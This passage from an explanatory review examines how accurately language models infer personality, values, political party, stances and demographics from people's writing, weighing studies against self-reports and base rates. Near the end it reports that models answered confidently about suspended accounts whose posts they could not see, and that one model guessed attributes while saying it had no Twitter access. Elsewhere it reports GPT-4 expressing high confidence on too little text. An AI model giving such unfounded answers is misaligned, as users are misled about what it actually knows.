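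The gap between GPT-4's error of 0.50 and the 0.68 from random draws is less impressive than it looks, because random draws are an easy baseline. If scores follow a normal distribution, drawing at random from it gives errors about 41% larger (a factor of √2) than always guessing its average. Dividing 0.68 by √2 gives 0.48, so guessing the population average for everybody might have done as well as GPT-4 did with the posts. This calculation is rough because people in the dataset were more open than the reference sample.

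GPT-4 described nearly everyone as open, which also makes its average error misleadingly low, since half of the people in the dataset scored 4.25 or higher out of 5 for openness. The error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter and 0.4 for the middle half, but 1.1 for the least open quarter, the people a reader would most want to distinguish from the rest.

Posts made a bigger difference in a few other cases. When the small model Llama 3.1 answered all the questions at once, its error on agreeableness fell from 1.33 without the posts to 0.68 with them. But 1.33 is a very large error. Mistral, another small model, had an error of 0.54 on the same trait without the posts when it answered one question at a time. Llama's improvement may therefore come more from correcting strange default answers than from learning about individuals.

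Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models each person's true trait scores and asked them to fill in the questionnaire to match. Only GPT-4 did this convincingly, and mainly for extraversion and neuroticism. Some of the small models' errors must therefore come from difficulty filling in the questionnaire, and a model that rated the author directly might avoid them.

The study is small, with about 31 people in each quarter. The models are also old, and three of the four are small. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and the other three have only 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than leading models. Di Cursi and colleagues say that newer commercial models may do better, especially with long texts.

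In their 2025 paper, they asked five models a simpler question, whether each trait was present in a text. The texts were student essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts, and no combination of model, text and prompt was consistently reliable. Adding detailed descriptions of the traits to the prompt produced fewer invalid answers but made the models label traits as present too often. Extraversion was among the hardest traits to identify, although it was one of the easiest in the two studies that asked for ratings. This may be partly because the simpler prompt told the models to evaluate the content of the text and not the person. The Reddit texts were also short, with a median of 25 words.

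### Interviews and guided chats

Status updates may contain too little information about personality, in which case a model should do better with a long, personal conversation. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, tested this with interviews in which 555 American adults talked about stressful and emotional experiences. Of these adults, 518 had complete scores on a ten-item personality questionnaire. The models were GPT-4.1 mini, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a version of DeepSeek. The highest correlation between a model's trait scores and the questionnaire scores was 0.25, for conscientiousness. The highest for a single questionnaire item was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy". On "is outgoing, sociable", all three models' answers correlated negatively with people's own answers. Repeated runs nevertheless agreed closely, as they had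 in the Facebook study.

A newer model did no better. In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported results for GPT-5 mini on the same 518 people, whose interviews averaged almost 3,000 words. Its best correlation was 0.16, again for conscientiousness. The correlations for openness and neuroticism were close to zero, and the correlation for extraversion was −0.09. Telling the model to reason step by step before scoring made almost no difference. GPT-5 mini is a small model from 2025, so a leading model from late 2026 might do better. But these results give little reason to expect a model to do better just because it is newer, and the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in Peters and Matz's study was small enough to be due to chance.

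Training on questionnaire scores helped much more. Zhu and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the interviews and tested it on the other 20%, about 104 people. In the better of two training runs, correlations reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness. The correlation for openness remained slightly negative, and the one for extraversion was 0.39 in one run and 0.17 in the other. Similarly, *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports that agreement with self-reports was higher for more customised models and lowest for language models that had not been fine-tuned.

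A correlation of 0.72 would be by far the best result in this section, but the model may have achieved it partly by identifying which group each person came from. The 518 people came from five earlier studies, one each of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, first-year students, and other adults. The interview questions differed between studies, so a trained model could easily tell which group someone belonged to. If average scores also differed between groups, the model could do well by predicting each person's group average. In a related test with a simpler method, training on 82 people predicted conscientiousness better than training on 414 did (0.58 against 0.48). That would make sense if the useful pattern were simple enough to learn from a few people, though Zhu and colleagues suggest that an untuned setting may be responsible. Separate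 correlations within each group would show how much the model had learned about individuals.

More favourable results come from other kinds of private text. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues had models score people's streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores agreed moderately with self-reports and also predicted daily behaviour and mental health. Ringwald says in the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind* that personality shows even in "mundane, everyday experiences and passing thoughts". People may leave many of those thoughts out of their public posts.

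Researchers can also use a model to interview people. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash hold 20 short chats with each participant, on subjects such as a recent mistake or something important they had to get done that week. Scores based on the chats correlated with a 50-item questionnaire at 0.38 for agreeableness and 0.58 for extraversion, the highest correlation for any trait. With only 33 participants, the confidence interval for the 0.58 runs from about 0.30 to 0.77. Di Cursi and colleagues' review describes an experiment with 600 people in which correlations averaged about 0.44 when a chatbot set out to assess personality and were lowest when it behaved as an ordinary assistant.

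It makes sense that questions help, because an interviewer can ask Ruth how she handles mistakes, whereas someone reading her comments can learn this only if she happens to write about one. These higher correlations therefore shouldn't be used to estimate what someone could learn from her comments.

Matšenas and colleagues' participants rated the chat profile and the questionnaire profile as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5, even for agreeableness and extraversion, where the two methods gave significantly different scores. Asking people whether their profiles look right is therefore a weak test. The model's stated confidence is also an unreliable guide. In a test described by 360info, an outlet for articles by academics, GPT-4 often expressed high confidence in personality estimates based on too little text.

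### Can noisy questionnaires explain the low correlations?

Marengo et al. and Zhu et al. both point out that their questionnaires were noisy. People misread items or answer differently on a bad day, and with only two items per trait, one odd answer changes the score a lot.

There is a standard correction for such noise. Suppose a questionnaire score is the person's true score plus random noise. Reliability is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from true differences between people, so a reliability of 0.7 means that 30% is noise. The noise is unrelated to anything in the person's posts, so it doesn't change how far the scores and the profile vary together (their covariance). It does make the scores more spread out. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so the noise multiplies it by the square root of the reliability. The same happens with noise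 in the profile. To undo both effects, one divides by both square roots:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability of questionnaire} \times \text{reliability of profile}}}$$

If two measures each have a reliability of 0.7, correcting an observed correlation of 0.29 for measurement error gives 0.29/0.7, or 0.41. Marengo and colleagues corrected only for error in the questionnaire. Its reliability for openness was 0.42, so their correlation of 0.20 became 0.20/√0.42, or 0.31.

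The correction helps show whether, and how strongly, writing and personality are related, but it doesn't help anyone judge Ruth, because her profile still has the same errors, in unknown directions. The figure of 0.41 describes a profile without random noise, but the person judging her has only the noisy one. Correcting for the questionnaire alone is fairer, since that estimates how closely the actual profile follows the true trait. This gives 0.29/√0.7, or 0.35, and raises the estimated chance of placing someone on the correct side of the median from 59% to 61%. Even a correlation of 0.41 would raise it to only about 64%.

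The correction can also be too large. Marengo and colleagues, like Zhu and colleagues, estimated reliability from how strongly answers to different items on the same trait correlate. Two items that cover different sides of a trait may correlate weakly even if people answer both carefully and consistently, but the correction treats all of the difference between the answers as noise. In Marengo and colleagues' study, agreeableness had an estimated reliability of only 0.32, which is why its correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.24.

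Noise explains even less of Peters and Matz's result, because they used a 100-item questionnaire, and longer questionnaires are generally more reliable. If its reliability was 0.9, correcting for noise would raise the correlation only from 0.29 to 0.31.

Finally, the correction accounts only for random errors. If Ruth presents herself as organised both in the questionnaire and in her comments, a profile could match her self-report because it reflects her self-image. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe their models' estimates as predictions of self-reported scores, not measurements of personality.

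### Values in a survey and in people's own words

A questionnaire can also be reliable but ask about the wrong things. Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Values in Words*, argue this about values, the broad principles that people consider important in life. They asked 767 people to write for at least six minutes about their central values and for another six about everything they had done in the past week. The participants also completed the Schwartz Value Survey, which has people rate the importance of 57 items and combines the ratings into scores for ten values, such as tradition, security and power.

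Boyd and colleagues looked for words that tended to occur together and found 16 themes in the values essays (including religion, honesty and work) and 27 in the essays about the past week. They then compared how often each person used words from the value themes with that person's survey scores. Some pairs matched as expected; for example, people who wrote more about religion scored higher on tradition. But most relationships were weak or absent, much weaker than one would expect from two measures of the same thing.

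The essays were better than the survey at predicting what people said they had done. Of the 27 behaviour themes, 14 were related to at least one value theme from the essays, while only 6 were related to the survey's values. Boyd and colleagues conclude that a fixed survey can be inadequate as "ground truth" for values. If they are right, a low correlation between Ruth's comments and a survey might be partly due to the survey's limitations.

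That point is reasonable, but the evidence for it is modest. Boyd and colleagues counted even correlations of about 0.10 as relationships. The essays' 16 themes gave more chances of a match than the survey's ten values. The behaviours also came from essays, so someone who likes writing about family could score highly on family as both a value and a behaviour.

One of Boyd and colleagues' own examples shows how fragile word counts can be. "Participant Z" wrote an 84-word essay about being moral, working honestly and staying positive. The researchers find Z's survey scores uninformative but see strong guiding principles in the word counts, including a score of 4.76% for work against an average of 1.10%. The 4.76% is four words, apparently "work", "hard" and two uses of "best", which is on the list of work words even though one use is in a sentence about "hoping for the best".

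Public posts matched the survey even less well than the essays did. Boyd and colleagues applied their themes to Facebook updates, and 1,260 of the users had also taken the survey. These users' mentions of honesty, work or empathy did not correlate above the researchers' threshold with any of the ten survey values. This isn't surprising, since people rarely use Facebook to list their principles. Tools for finding values in text have improved since, but five years later Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues (2020), in *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, still described them as at an early stage compared with tools for personality.

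### Public figures: character or reputation?

Correlations are much higher when models rate famous people. Cao and Kosinski (2024), in *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities*, had ChatGPT-4 complete a ten-item personality questionnaire about 226 public figures and compared its answers with the average ratings from 600 people. The correlations ranged from 0.76 for openness to 0.87 for agreeableness. Individual human raters' answers correlated less strongly with the average, at 0.56 to 0.66.

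But these ratings measure reputation. Cao and Kosinski asked the model how far "most people" would agree that, for example, Donald Trump is extraverted, and compared its answer with what other people thought of him. None of the public figures filled in a questionnaire. The model had no writing sample, only a name and whatever articles, books and posts about that person were in its training data. Cao and Kosinski caution that such material may not reflect what public figures are actually like.

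In *Large language models know how the personality of public figures is perceived*, Cao and Kosinski (2024) predicted people's ratings of public figures' personalities from GPT-3's internal representations of the figures' names. The correlations were 0.78 to 0.88, but fell to between 0.53 and 0.70 after controlling for demographics and how likeable people found each figure. Part of the original accuracy therefore came from information about whether the public likes someone.

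ChatGPT-4's rankings are consistent with this. Its ten least agreeable figures were all dictators, murderers, cult or militia leaders, or others notorious for violence. Mother Teresa and Walt Disney were among the most agreeable. The Zodiac Killer, a murderer police never identified, was among the ten least extraverted. Nobody knows how sociable he was, but people can still have an impression of him, and the model can reproduce it.

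Ruth has no such reputation, so the high correlations for celebrities don't apply to her. They do matter when profiling a well-known columnist, because a model given the columnist's name may describe what people say about her instead of what her columns show. Removing the name may not prevent this if the model can still identify the columns as hers.

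## Tests that guess which political side a user is on

Language models guess people's politics more accurately than their personalities. When models rated personality from Facebook posts, they put people on the correct side of the median about 54% to 60% of the time. In Lee and colleagues' study, GPT-4o picked the right party for roughly 80% of Reddit users, even when their comments in political forums were left out. But those users were committed partisans and the model had only two parties to choose from, so the figure doesn't apply to an ordinary commenter like Ruth.

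### Republicans and Democrats on two websites

The Debate.org data covered 3,511 people who had named their party on the site, split almost evenly between Republicans and Democrats. The labels for the 1,992 Reddit users were based on the partisan forum where each had received upvotes. The person-level scores come from the maximum-confidence rule, which uses only each person's highest-rated texts.

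| What GPT-4o judged | Debate.org (macro F1) | Reddit (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|
| A single text | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| A person, from non-political topics | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| A person, from political topics | 0.750 | 0.829 |

Because the parties were the same size, macro F1 is close to plain accuracy here.

GPT-4o's single-text scores are unimpressive. They were only slightly higher than those of the best classifiers trained on the same data, which reached 0.615 on Debate.org and 0.585 on Reddit, although GPT-4o needed no training examples. Some of its errors may not be misreadings, because the prompt asked which party the writer's position was closer to, while the reference answer was the writer's own party. If a Democrat argues against gun control, "Republican" is a sensible answer to the question but counts as wrong.

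Combining texts helped much more on Reddit than on Debate.org, probably because Reddit users had about 21 non-political texts each to choose from, compared with five. On both sites, the final judgement used only about two texts per person. In a second analysis, Lee and colleagues split the data into five parts and scored each separately. The Reddit score for non-political topics fell from 0.799 to 0.689, most likely because each part held only a fraction of each person's texts. Someone with a short comment history should be harder to classify for the same reason.

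In that second analysis, an ordinary majority vote scored 0.642 on Reddit's non-political topics, so favouring the confident judgements gained about 0.05. On Debate.org the gain was under 0.02. The confidence ratings help find a person's most revealing texts, but they don't identify people who have no side. If all of Ruth's comments got a rating of 1, this rule would still assign her a party.

### Topics that give people away

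On Debate.org, arguments about religion (0.742) revealed a person's party almost as well as arguments about politics (0.750). Science (0.698), health (0.687) and economics were also among the more revealing topics, while sports, music, fashion and films revealed less. GPT-4o and a much smaller model, Llama 3.1, did well on mostly the same topics, with correlations of 0.76 on Debate.org and 0.84 on Reddit. GPT-4o's topic scores on the two sites also correlated, at 0.67. The differences therefore seem to come mainly from the topics themselves.

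Lee and colleagues offer two explanations. People may discuss some topics in language that resembles political debate, and people who debate politics may also be drawn to some topics and use their political vocabulary there. On Debate.org, both kinds of closeness to politics correlated with higher scores (0.47 to 0.63). It's hard to say which matters more, because there were only 22 topics and the two kinds of closeness tended to occur together.

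Democrats on Reddit used "EV" and "Rivian" (an electric car maker) more than Republicans did. Both parties used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally on Debate.org, yet GPT-4o's guesses were confident for texts containing them, so it must have been using more than how often each party says a word. Its confidence was low for texts containing "car", "penny" and "foods", and would probably be low for Ruth's comments about parking too.

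Some of this "non-political" text is probably political. GPT-4o sorted the Reddit forums into topics from their descriptions, and it put r/MarchAgainstNazis under society, r/climateskeptics under science and r/Anarcho_Capitalism under philosophy. Lee and colleagues also picked their users from threads that were popular in September 2024, less than two months before a presidential election, when politics probably came up in all sorts of forums.

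They checked for this by training a filter to remove political-looking texts from the non-political topics. GPT-4o then scored 0.722 on Reddit and 0.670 on Debate.org, on the half of the users set aside for this check. The filter was mediocre on Reddit, with a macro F1 of 0.673 at telling political forums from others, so some political text presumably got through. For everyday writing by partisans, about 0.7 is a fairer estimate than 0.8, and it may still be a little high.

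It isn't clear whether a person would do better. The team members who were right 85% of the time had an easier task, because they could see comments from the partisan forums and each thread's title. Even so, any two of them agreed only about 79% of the time (Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.576).

### Partisans are easier than everyone else

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their users were more willing than average to reveal their political side. The study had no separate label for moderates or non-voters. Two older Twitter studies suggest that this kind of selection can greatly inflate accuracy.

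Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, compared three groups of Americans. A classifier based mainly on words and hashtags correctly identified the side of 91% of politicians, 84% of users who declared a side in their profiles, and 68% of users who sometimes tweeted about politics but didn't mention a party in their profiles. The researchers call this last group politically modest.

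Even the 68% accuracy overstates how well the classifier did. Of the 262 modest users, 157 were Democrats, so answering "Democrat" every time would have been right 60% of the time. These users' politics were also unusually easy to identify for people who don't advertise them. Cohen and Ruths started with 10,000 users and paid people to read up to ten politically relevant tweets by each user. They kept a user only if at least three of five readers agreed on the party, which left about 3%. Most of the others had probably written too little about politics for anyone to label them.

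Training on one group and testing on another gave accuracies between 54% and 72%. The paper's text also mentions a figure of 11% for a classifier trained on politicians and tested on modest users, but this contradicts its own table and is almost certainly a mistake. (With two possible answers, a classifier that is wrong 89% of the time would be excellent if one swapped its answers.)

Cohen and Ruths still relied on readers' guesses for the modest group. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017) instead asked 3,938 American Twitter users to place themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal. For comparison, they also collected 13,651 users who followed four well-known politicians from one side and none of four from the other, a method closer to how earlier researchers had found partisans.

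They scored their classifier by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen liberal as more liberal than a randomly chosen conservative. Guessing gives 0.5. These results use only political words, such as "government" and the names of politicians:

| Groups the classifier had to tell apart | AUC | Political words per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of one side's politicians | 0.97 | 26 to 30 |
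| Very conservative and very liberal | 0.79 | 8 |
| Conservative and liberal | 0.68 | 5 to 6 |
| Moderately conservative and moderately liberal | 0.59 | 4 to 5 |

The followers used more than three times as many political words as people who called themselves very liberal or very conservative. People at the midpoint of the scale used the fewest, about 4 per 1,000.

When the program had to choose among all seven positions, its best accuracy was 27.6%, compared with 19.6% for always giving the most common answer. Those figures understate how well it did, because most of its mistakes were only one step away on the scale. After the researchers removed people in the exact middle, its predictions of people's left-right positions correlated with their answers at 0.37. That would put someone on the correct side of the median about 62% of the time, not much better than the personality profiles.

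Accuracy in more recent work still depends heavily on who is in the sample. Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023), in *Party Prediction for Twitter*, reviewed earlier methods and found reported accuracies from 66% to 97%. They note that politicians are easier to classify than the public, and that researchers often sample only very active or very partisan members of the public. POLITICS, a language model in their review, was right less than half the time at sorting Twitter users into left, right and centre. It did well in Pelrine and colleagues' own test, which had two categories instead of three and used people with party words in their profiles. Because the tests used different people, the lack of a centre category may not explain the whole difference.

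Language models may have narrowed the gap in accuracy between partisans and everyone else, since they can use clues that a list of political words misses. We can't tell from Lee and colleagues' results, because nobody in their study was labelled a moderate. They also used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and much stronger models are now available. A fair test would give one of these newer models posts by people like Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues' survey participants, including people like the 399 the researchers excluded for describing their politics as "apathetic" or "other".

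### What 80% becomes in an ordinary comment section

Suppose 1,000 people comment on a newspaper's articles, with 350 on the left, 350 on the right and 300 on neither side. A model that must answer "left" or "right" and correctly labels 80% of the partisans gets 560 people right. It mislabels all 300 of the others, so its overall accuracy is 56%. If the partisans are less vocal and the model correctly labels only 68% of them, its overall accuracy drops to 48%.

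When one side is much larger than the other, a model can also mislabel many people as members of the smaller side. In a forum with 900 left-wing and 100 right-wing members, a model that is right about 80% of each group correctly labels 80 right-wing members but also labels 180 left-wing members as right-wing. Only 31% of the people it labels right-wing are right-wing. Test data with equal numbers from each side hide this problem, which would affect anyone using the model to find members of a political minority.

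### More than two parties

Most democracies have more than two significant parties. *Does Twitter know your political views?* (2022) presents a dataset for studying how to predict a user's party in such a system, a task it calls "far more challenging" than the American one and says researchers have neglected. If a model places 80% of users in the correct half of the political spectrum, and then predicts the correct party for 60% of those users, it is right about the party for only 48% of all users.

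Predicting a user's party is also different from predicting their place on the left-right scale. *Fine-Grained Prediction of Political Leaning on Social Media with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) treats the two separately, partly because parties move between elections. If Ruth's party moves right and she keeps voting for it out of habit, her vote no longer indicates the same place on the scale.

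*Parsimonious Data* (2017) used the political posts and pages that Danes had liked on Facebook to predict their votes in a multiparty system. These likes are a more direct signal than writing, but they exist only for the 23% of Danes who had liked something by a political actor during the two years studied, and those people were probably more politically active than the rest.

Even a model that knows someone's views may choose the wrong party. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 Germans and asked which party each should vote for. It suggested the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard formula that matches voters to parties on the issues they care about did, and it hardly ever suggested Die Linke or the BSW. Gemini's task was to give advice, and the formula doesn't show how anyone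 voted. But a model that infers Ruth's party from her comments also has to match opinions to a party, and it could make similar mistakes in addition to any misreading of her comments.

### Why a party label doesn't settle an issue

Suppose that 70% of left-wing people and 35% of right-wing people believe nuclear power is dangerous, and that the two sides are equally common. Without reading any of Ruth's comments, one would put the chance that she believes it at 52.5%. If the profile calls her left-wing and such labels are right 80% of the time, the chance becomes

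$$0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.35 = 0.63$$

So a label that is right 80% of the time gives only a 63% chance of guessing this belief correctly. A perfect label would raise that to only 70%, because 30% of left-wing people disagree. If both parties are evenly split on an issue, the label doesn't help predict a person's view of it.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested how well language models could predict the choices of participants in Brazil between pairs of policy proposals from the programmes of two presidential candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. A "bundle rule", which predicts choices from a person's political side, was right about 71% of left-wing participants' choices involving Lula's proposals. All the language models tested were right at least 80% of the time. The rule can't predict a choice between two proposals by the same candidate. On those choices, the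 models were right 65% to 77% of the time, so people's choices followed patterns that a left-or-right label doesn't capture.

A label can also make a profile sound more specific than it is. Once a model labels Ruth as left-wing, it can easily list left-wing opinions for her. They all depend on the same guess, so if it is wrong, many of them may be wrong too.

### Why facts such as location are easier

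People reveal other facts about themselves more directly than their politics. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how well nine language models could infer eight attributes from Reddit comments, including location, occupation, age and income. The best results reached about 85% accuracy, or 95% when the correct answer could be any of the model's top three guesses. Guessing a location is harder than guessing "Republican or Democrat" in that it has thousands of possible answers.

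"Beyond Memorization" gives the example of a commuter who complains about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn. The clue is strong because few people elsewhere would mention a hook turn on their own commute. Most clues to a person's party are much weaker. If 6% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans mention Taylor Swift, one mention raises the chance that the writer is a Democrat only from 50% to 60%.

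A different kind of selection also raises the 85% figure. Staab and colleagues sampled 520 profiles from forums that were likely to contain personal details, then read the comments themselves to create the reference answers. They recorded only 1,184 of the 4,160 possible answers (eight attributes per person), presumably because the comments didn't reveal the rest. They also rated how hard each answer was to find, and about three-quarters of the answers fell in the two easiest of five levels. More than half of the occupation answers were in the easiest level. The test therefore measures how often a model finds what a careful reader can find. That ability is worrying enough for privacy, but the test doesn't measure how often a model can work out a randomly chosen person's job.

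Accuracy can be lower when guesses are checked against information from outside the text. Yu, Símon and Wilson, in *The Neighborhood*, had people spend at least five minutes on a simulated social network, then compared GPT-4o's guesses with details the participants had given to a recruitment website. The model guessed gender correctly 78% of the time and age group 43%. Participants rated its guesses about their region as more accurate than those about their age, but some had typed their location into their profile.

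## Comparing posts with what the same people say elsewhere

Annotators can agree that a tweet supports face masks and still be wrong about the person who posted it. Researchers can check by asking that person, as Joseph and colleagues did with respondents to the COVID States Project, an online survey that questioned about 20,000 Americans at a time from April 2020 onwards. At the end of the survey, respondents could give their Twitter handle, and 14% did.

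Joseph and colleagues compared people's tweets with their survey answers on Donald Trump, masks, lockdowns and COVID-19 vaccines. They classified each person's answers as "pro", "anti" or "neutral". On Trump, for example, people who backed Biden counted as anti, and people who didn't know whom to vote for counted as neutral.

### One tweet and one survey answer

For each topic, the researchers grouped people by the stance they gave in the survey and by how much they tweeted. They drew up to 40 people from each group and took one tweet from each person, which gave 1,372 tweets by 1,129 people. Five of the researchers read the tweets themselves because they doubted they could anonymise them for outside readers without losing the meaning. Two readers labelled each tweet and rated their confidence, and a third settled disagreements.

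The two readers were supposed to be very confident only if the author's position was explicit, and when both were very confident, they agreed on almost every tweet. Tweets about lockdowns were much harder to judge. Neither reader was very confident about 61% of them, and on those their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Before comparing the labels with the survey, the researchers dropped tweets that either reader had marked "not at all confident". In the rest, the readers nearly always recognised people whose survey answers were anti-Trump, pro-mask, pro-vaccine or on either side of the lockdown question. They almost never recognised people who were neutral on any of the four subjects.

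The study's design explains part of this. Readers mostly used "neutral" for tweets that gave no sign of a position, and they were instructed to mark such tweets "not at all confident", so few of these tweets reached the comparison. The neutral category was also very broad. The lockdown stance combined four questions, each scored from 1 (strongly disapprove) to 4 (strongly approve), and only totals of 14 or more counted as pro. Someone who mildly approved of every measure, answering 3 each time, scored 12 and counted as neutral, so a reader who called that person pro-lockdown made only a small mistake.

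Putting people on the wrong side is a more serious error. Excluding neutrals, about 30% of the people whom readers judged to be pro-vaccine or pro-mask had given the opposite answer in the survey, as had about 25% of those judged to be anti-Trump. Readers were more accurate in the other direction. More than 90% of the people they judged to be pro-Trump, anti-mask, anti-vaccine or anti-lockdown had given the same answer in the survey.

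None of these figures is an error rate for the population, because the researchers sampled equal numbers of mask opponents and supporters, while the survey respondents included 15 opponents for every 66 supporters. A rough correction lowers the share of pro-mask readings that were wrong from 30% to about 9%. In the even sample, 30 opponents were misread as pro-mask for every 70 supporters read correctly, so an opponent was 30/70, or 0.43, times as likely as a supporter to be read as pro-mask. At the survey's ratio, that makes 15 × 0.43 = 6.4 misread opponents for every 66 supporters read correctly, which gives an error rate of 6.4/72.4, or about 9%.

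The same correction makes the good results look worse:

| How readers labelled the person | Opposite survey answer, even sample | Rough estimate for all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-mask | about 30% | 9% |
| Pro-vaccine | about 30% | 12% |
| Anti-Trump | about 25% | 15% |
| Pro-Trump | under 10% | up to 17% |
| Anti-vaccine | under 10% | up to 25% |
| Anti-mask | under 10% | up to 33% |

The last column assumes that people who tweet about a subject are split the same way as all respondents, which may not be true. But it shows that a label for a minority opinion is less reliable than it looks in a balanced test, just as it was for right-wing members of a left-wing forum.

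### Why tweets and survey answers differ

Some people had changed their minds. Most of the vaccine tweets were about getting the injection, and some of the people who posted them seem to have said earlier, in the survey, that they didn't want it. Most of the mask surveys dated from May and June 2020, when the official advice was still changing, while most of the mask tweets came from July onwards, after masks had become a partisan issue.

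The meaning of a clue can also change over time. Early in the pandemic, retweeting Rick Scott, a senator for Florida, suggested support for masks. Within months he was making both pro-mask and anti-mask statements, so a program that still treated retweeting him as a sign of support would have made mistakes.

Joseph and colleagues found that, at every interval, two survey answers from the same person matched substantially more often than a tweet and a survey answer the same length of time apart. So people changing their minds can't be the only reason tweets and survey answers differ. The size of the gap is hard to interpret, though. Repeated surveys ask the same question in the same words, so someone who misunderstands it will often do so twice. The tweets also came from the even sample, which has many neutrals, while the pairs of survey answers seem to come from everyone who gave a handle.

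Another cause is that the two records measured different things. The survey recorded how people voted, while the readers judged those people's opinions of Trump and were instructed to treat "anti-Trump" as "pro-Biden" unless the critic was obviously a conservative. A Republican who complained about Trump but voted for him anyway could therefore be labeled pro-Biden even if the readers understood the tweet correctly.

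Both the readers and the survey respondents also made mistakes. The instructions allowed readers to infer from a pro-mask tweet that someone was pro-vaccine, since the two opinions usually go together. That inference is wrong for people who wore a mask and distrusted the vaccine. Some respondents probably entered somebody else's handle. The researchers removed names such as @john and @Google, accounts with over 100,000 followers, and handles that more than one respondent had given, but these checks would have missed a believable wrong handle.

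Where readers' judgments of a tweet differed from the survey answer, the tweet consistently looked more liberal. Joseph and colleagues suggest that people may be less willing to express conservative views on Twitter, which leaned left, than in a survey. Vaccine opponents who later got vaccinated would also make the tweets look more liberal. So would Twitter handles matched to the wrong person, because Twitter users were more likely to be liberal than conservative. The study can't separate these explanations.

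The test was also hard because it used one tweet per person per subject. A model that reads someone's whole history has much more evidence. But if people leave certain opinions out of their posts, reading more posts won't reveal them.

### Language models and self-reports

Newer datasets that label users rather than single posts still tend to rely on annotators. *TwiUSD* (2025) labels Twitter users as for a given target, against it or neither. When labelling a follower, its annotators considered the stances of the accounts that person followed. If Ruth follows a politician in order to argue with him, his stance could influence her label. *PolitiSky24* (2025) covers Bluesky users' views on Trump and Kamala Harris. Humans labelled a small part of it, and a language model labelled the full dataset. Researchers can't use either dataset to repeat Joseph and colleagues' comparison, because the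 labels don't come from the users.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, had self-reports from a 2018 survey whose participants had given their Twitter handles, 1,384 of which still worked. They gave each handle to GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models that could search the web, and asked about its owner.

| Attribute | Possible answers | GPT-4o correct | o3 correct |
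|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 78% | 79% |
| Age group | 4 | 72% | 90% |
| Socioeconomic status | 3 | 88% | 65% |
| Political orientation | 3 | 59% | 42% |

Alizadeh and colleagues compare these results with random guessing, which would get 33% on political orientation. But always giving the most common answer might do much better. The original survey offered five political positions, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and the researchers merged the middle three into "moderate". If more than 59% of participants chose one of those three, which is quite possible, calling everybody a moderate would have beaten GPT-4o. The merging also counts some reasonable answers as errors, such as calling someone liberal who had chosen "somewhat liberal". The same caution applies to the 88% for socioeconomic status, because "middle class" also covered three of the five original answers.

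Small changes to the prompt greatly affected accuracy. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a link to each profile instead of the handle, with the same wording, its accuracy on political orientation fell from 59% to 34%. GPT-4o was also significantly less accurate for conservatives than for liberals and moderates. The participants had described their politics about seven years before the models looked them up. Some had probably changed their minds since then, which would make the models seem less accurate than they were.

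The models may not have based their answers on posts. In a separate experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues created 48 Twitter accounts for invented people, with tweets written by GPT-4o to match each person's age, class and politics. The platform suspended 21 of them. The models still gave answers about the suspended accounts, where only a name and a picture were visible, and their accuracy on gender and politics was about the same as for the others. On the 27 remaining accounts, the three models were right about "liberal or conservative" 48% to 52% of the time with the main prompt, no better than chance. Another model, Mistral, guessed people's attributes but, when asked to explain its choice, replied that it couldn't access Twitter accounts.

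The experiment was small, and the invented tweets were mostly mild remarks about topics like pancakes and homework. Still, anyone who asks a model about a named account should check that it has retrieved posts from that account. Pasting the posts into the prompt avoids the problem.

### Estimating how a country will vote

Mistakes about individuals matter less when the goal is an estimate for a whole population. In *Artificially intelligent opinion polling*, Cerina and Duch (2026) used tweets to estimate each US state's vote in the 2020 presidential election. Their sample was 4,459 people who had tweeted about Trump or Biden. They used GPT-3.5 to guess each person's age, sex, ethnicity, income, education, 2016 vote and 2020 choice from the person's last ten tweets, name, location and self-description.

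People who tweet about candidates are not typical voters, so the raw totals would be badly wrong. Cerina and Duch corrected them with multilevel regression and post-stratification, which estimates how each type of person votes, then weights the types by how common they are in each state. Suppose 80 of 100 users are graduates, and 60% of the graduates and 40% of the others support a candidate. The raw total is 56%. If only 40% of the state's voters are graduates, the corrected figure is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40%, or 48%. Cerina and Duch used more than 117,000 types, each a combination of state, age, income and other characteristics.

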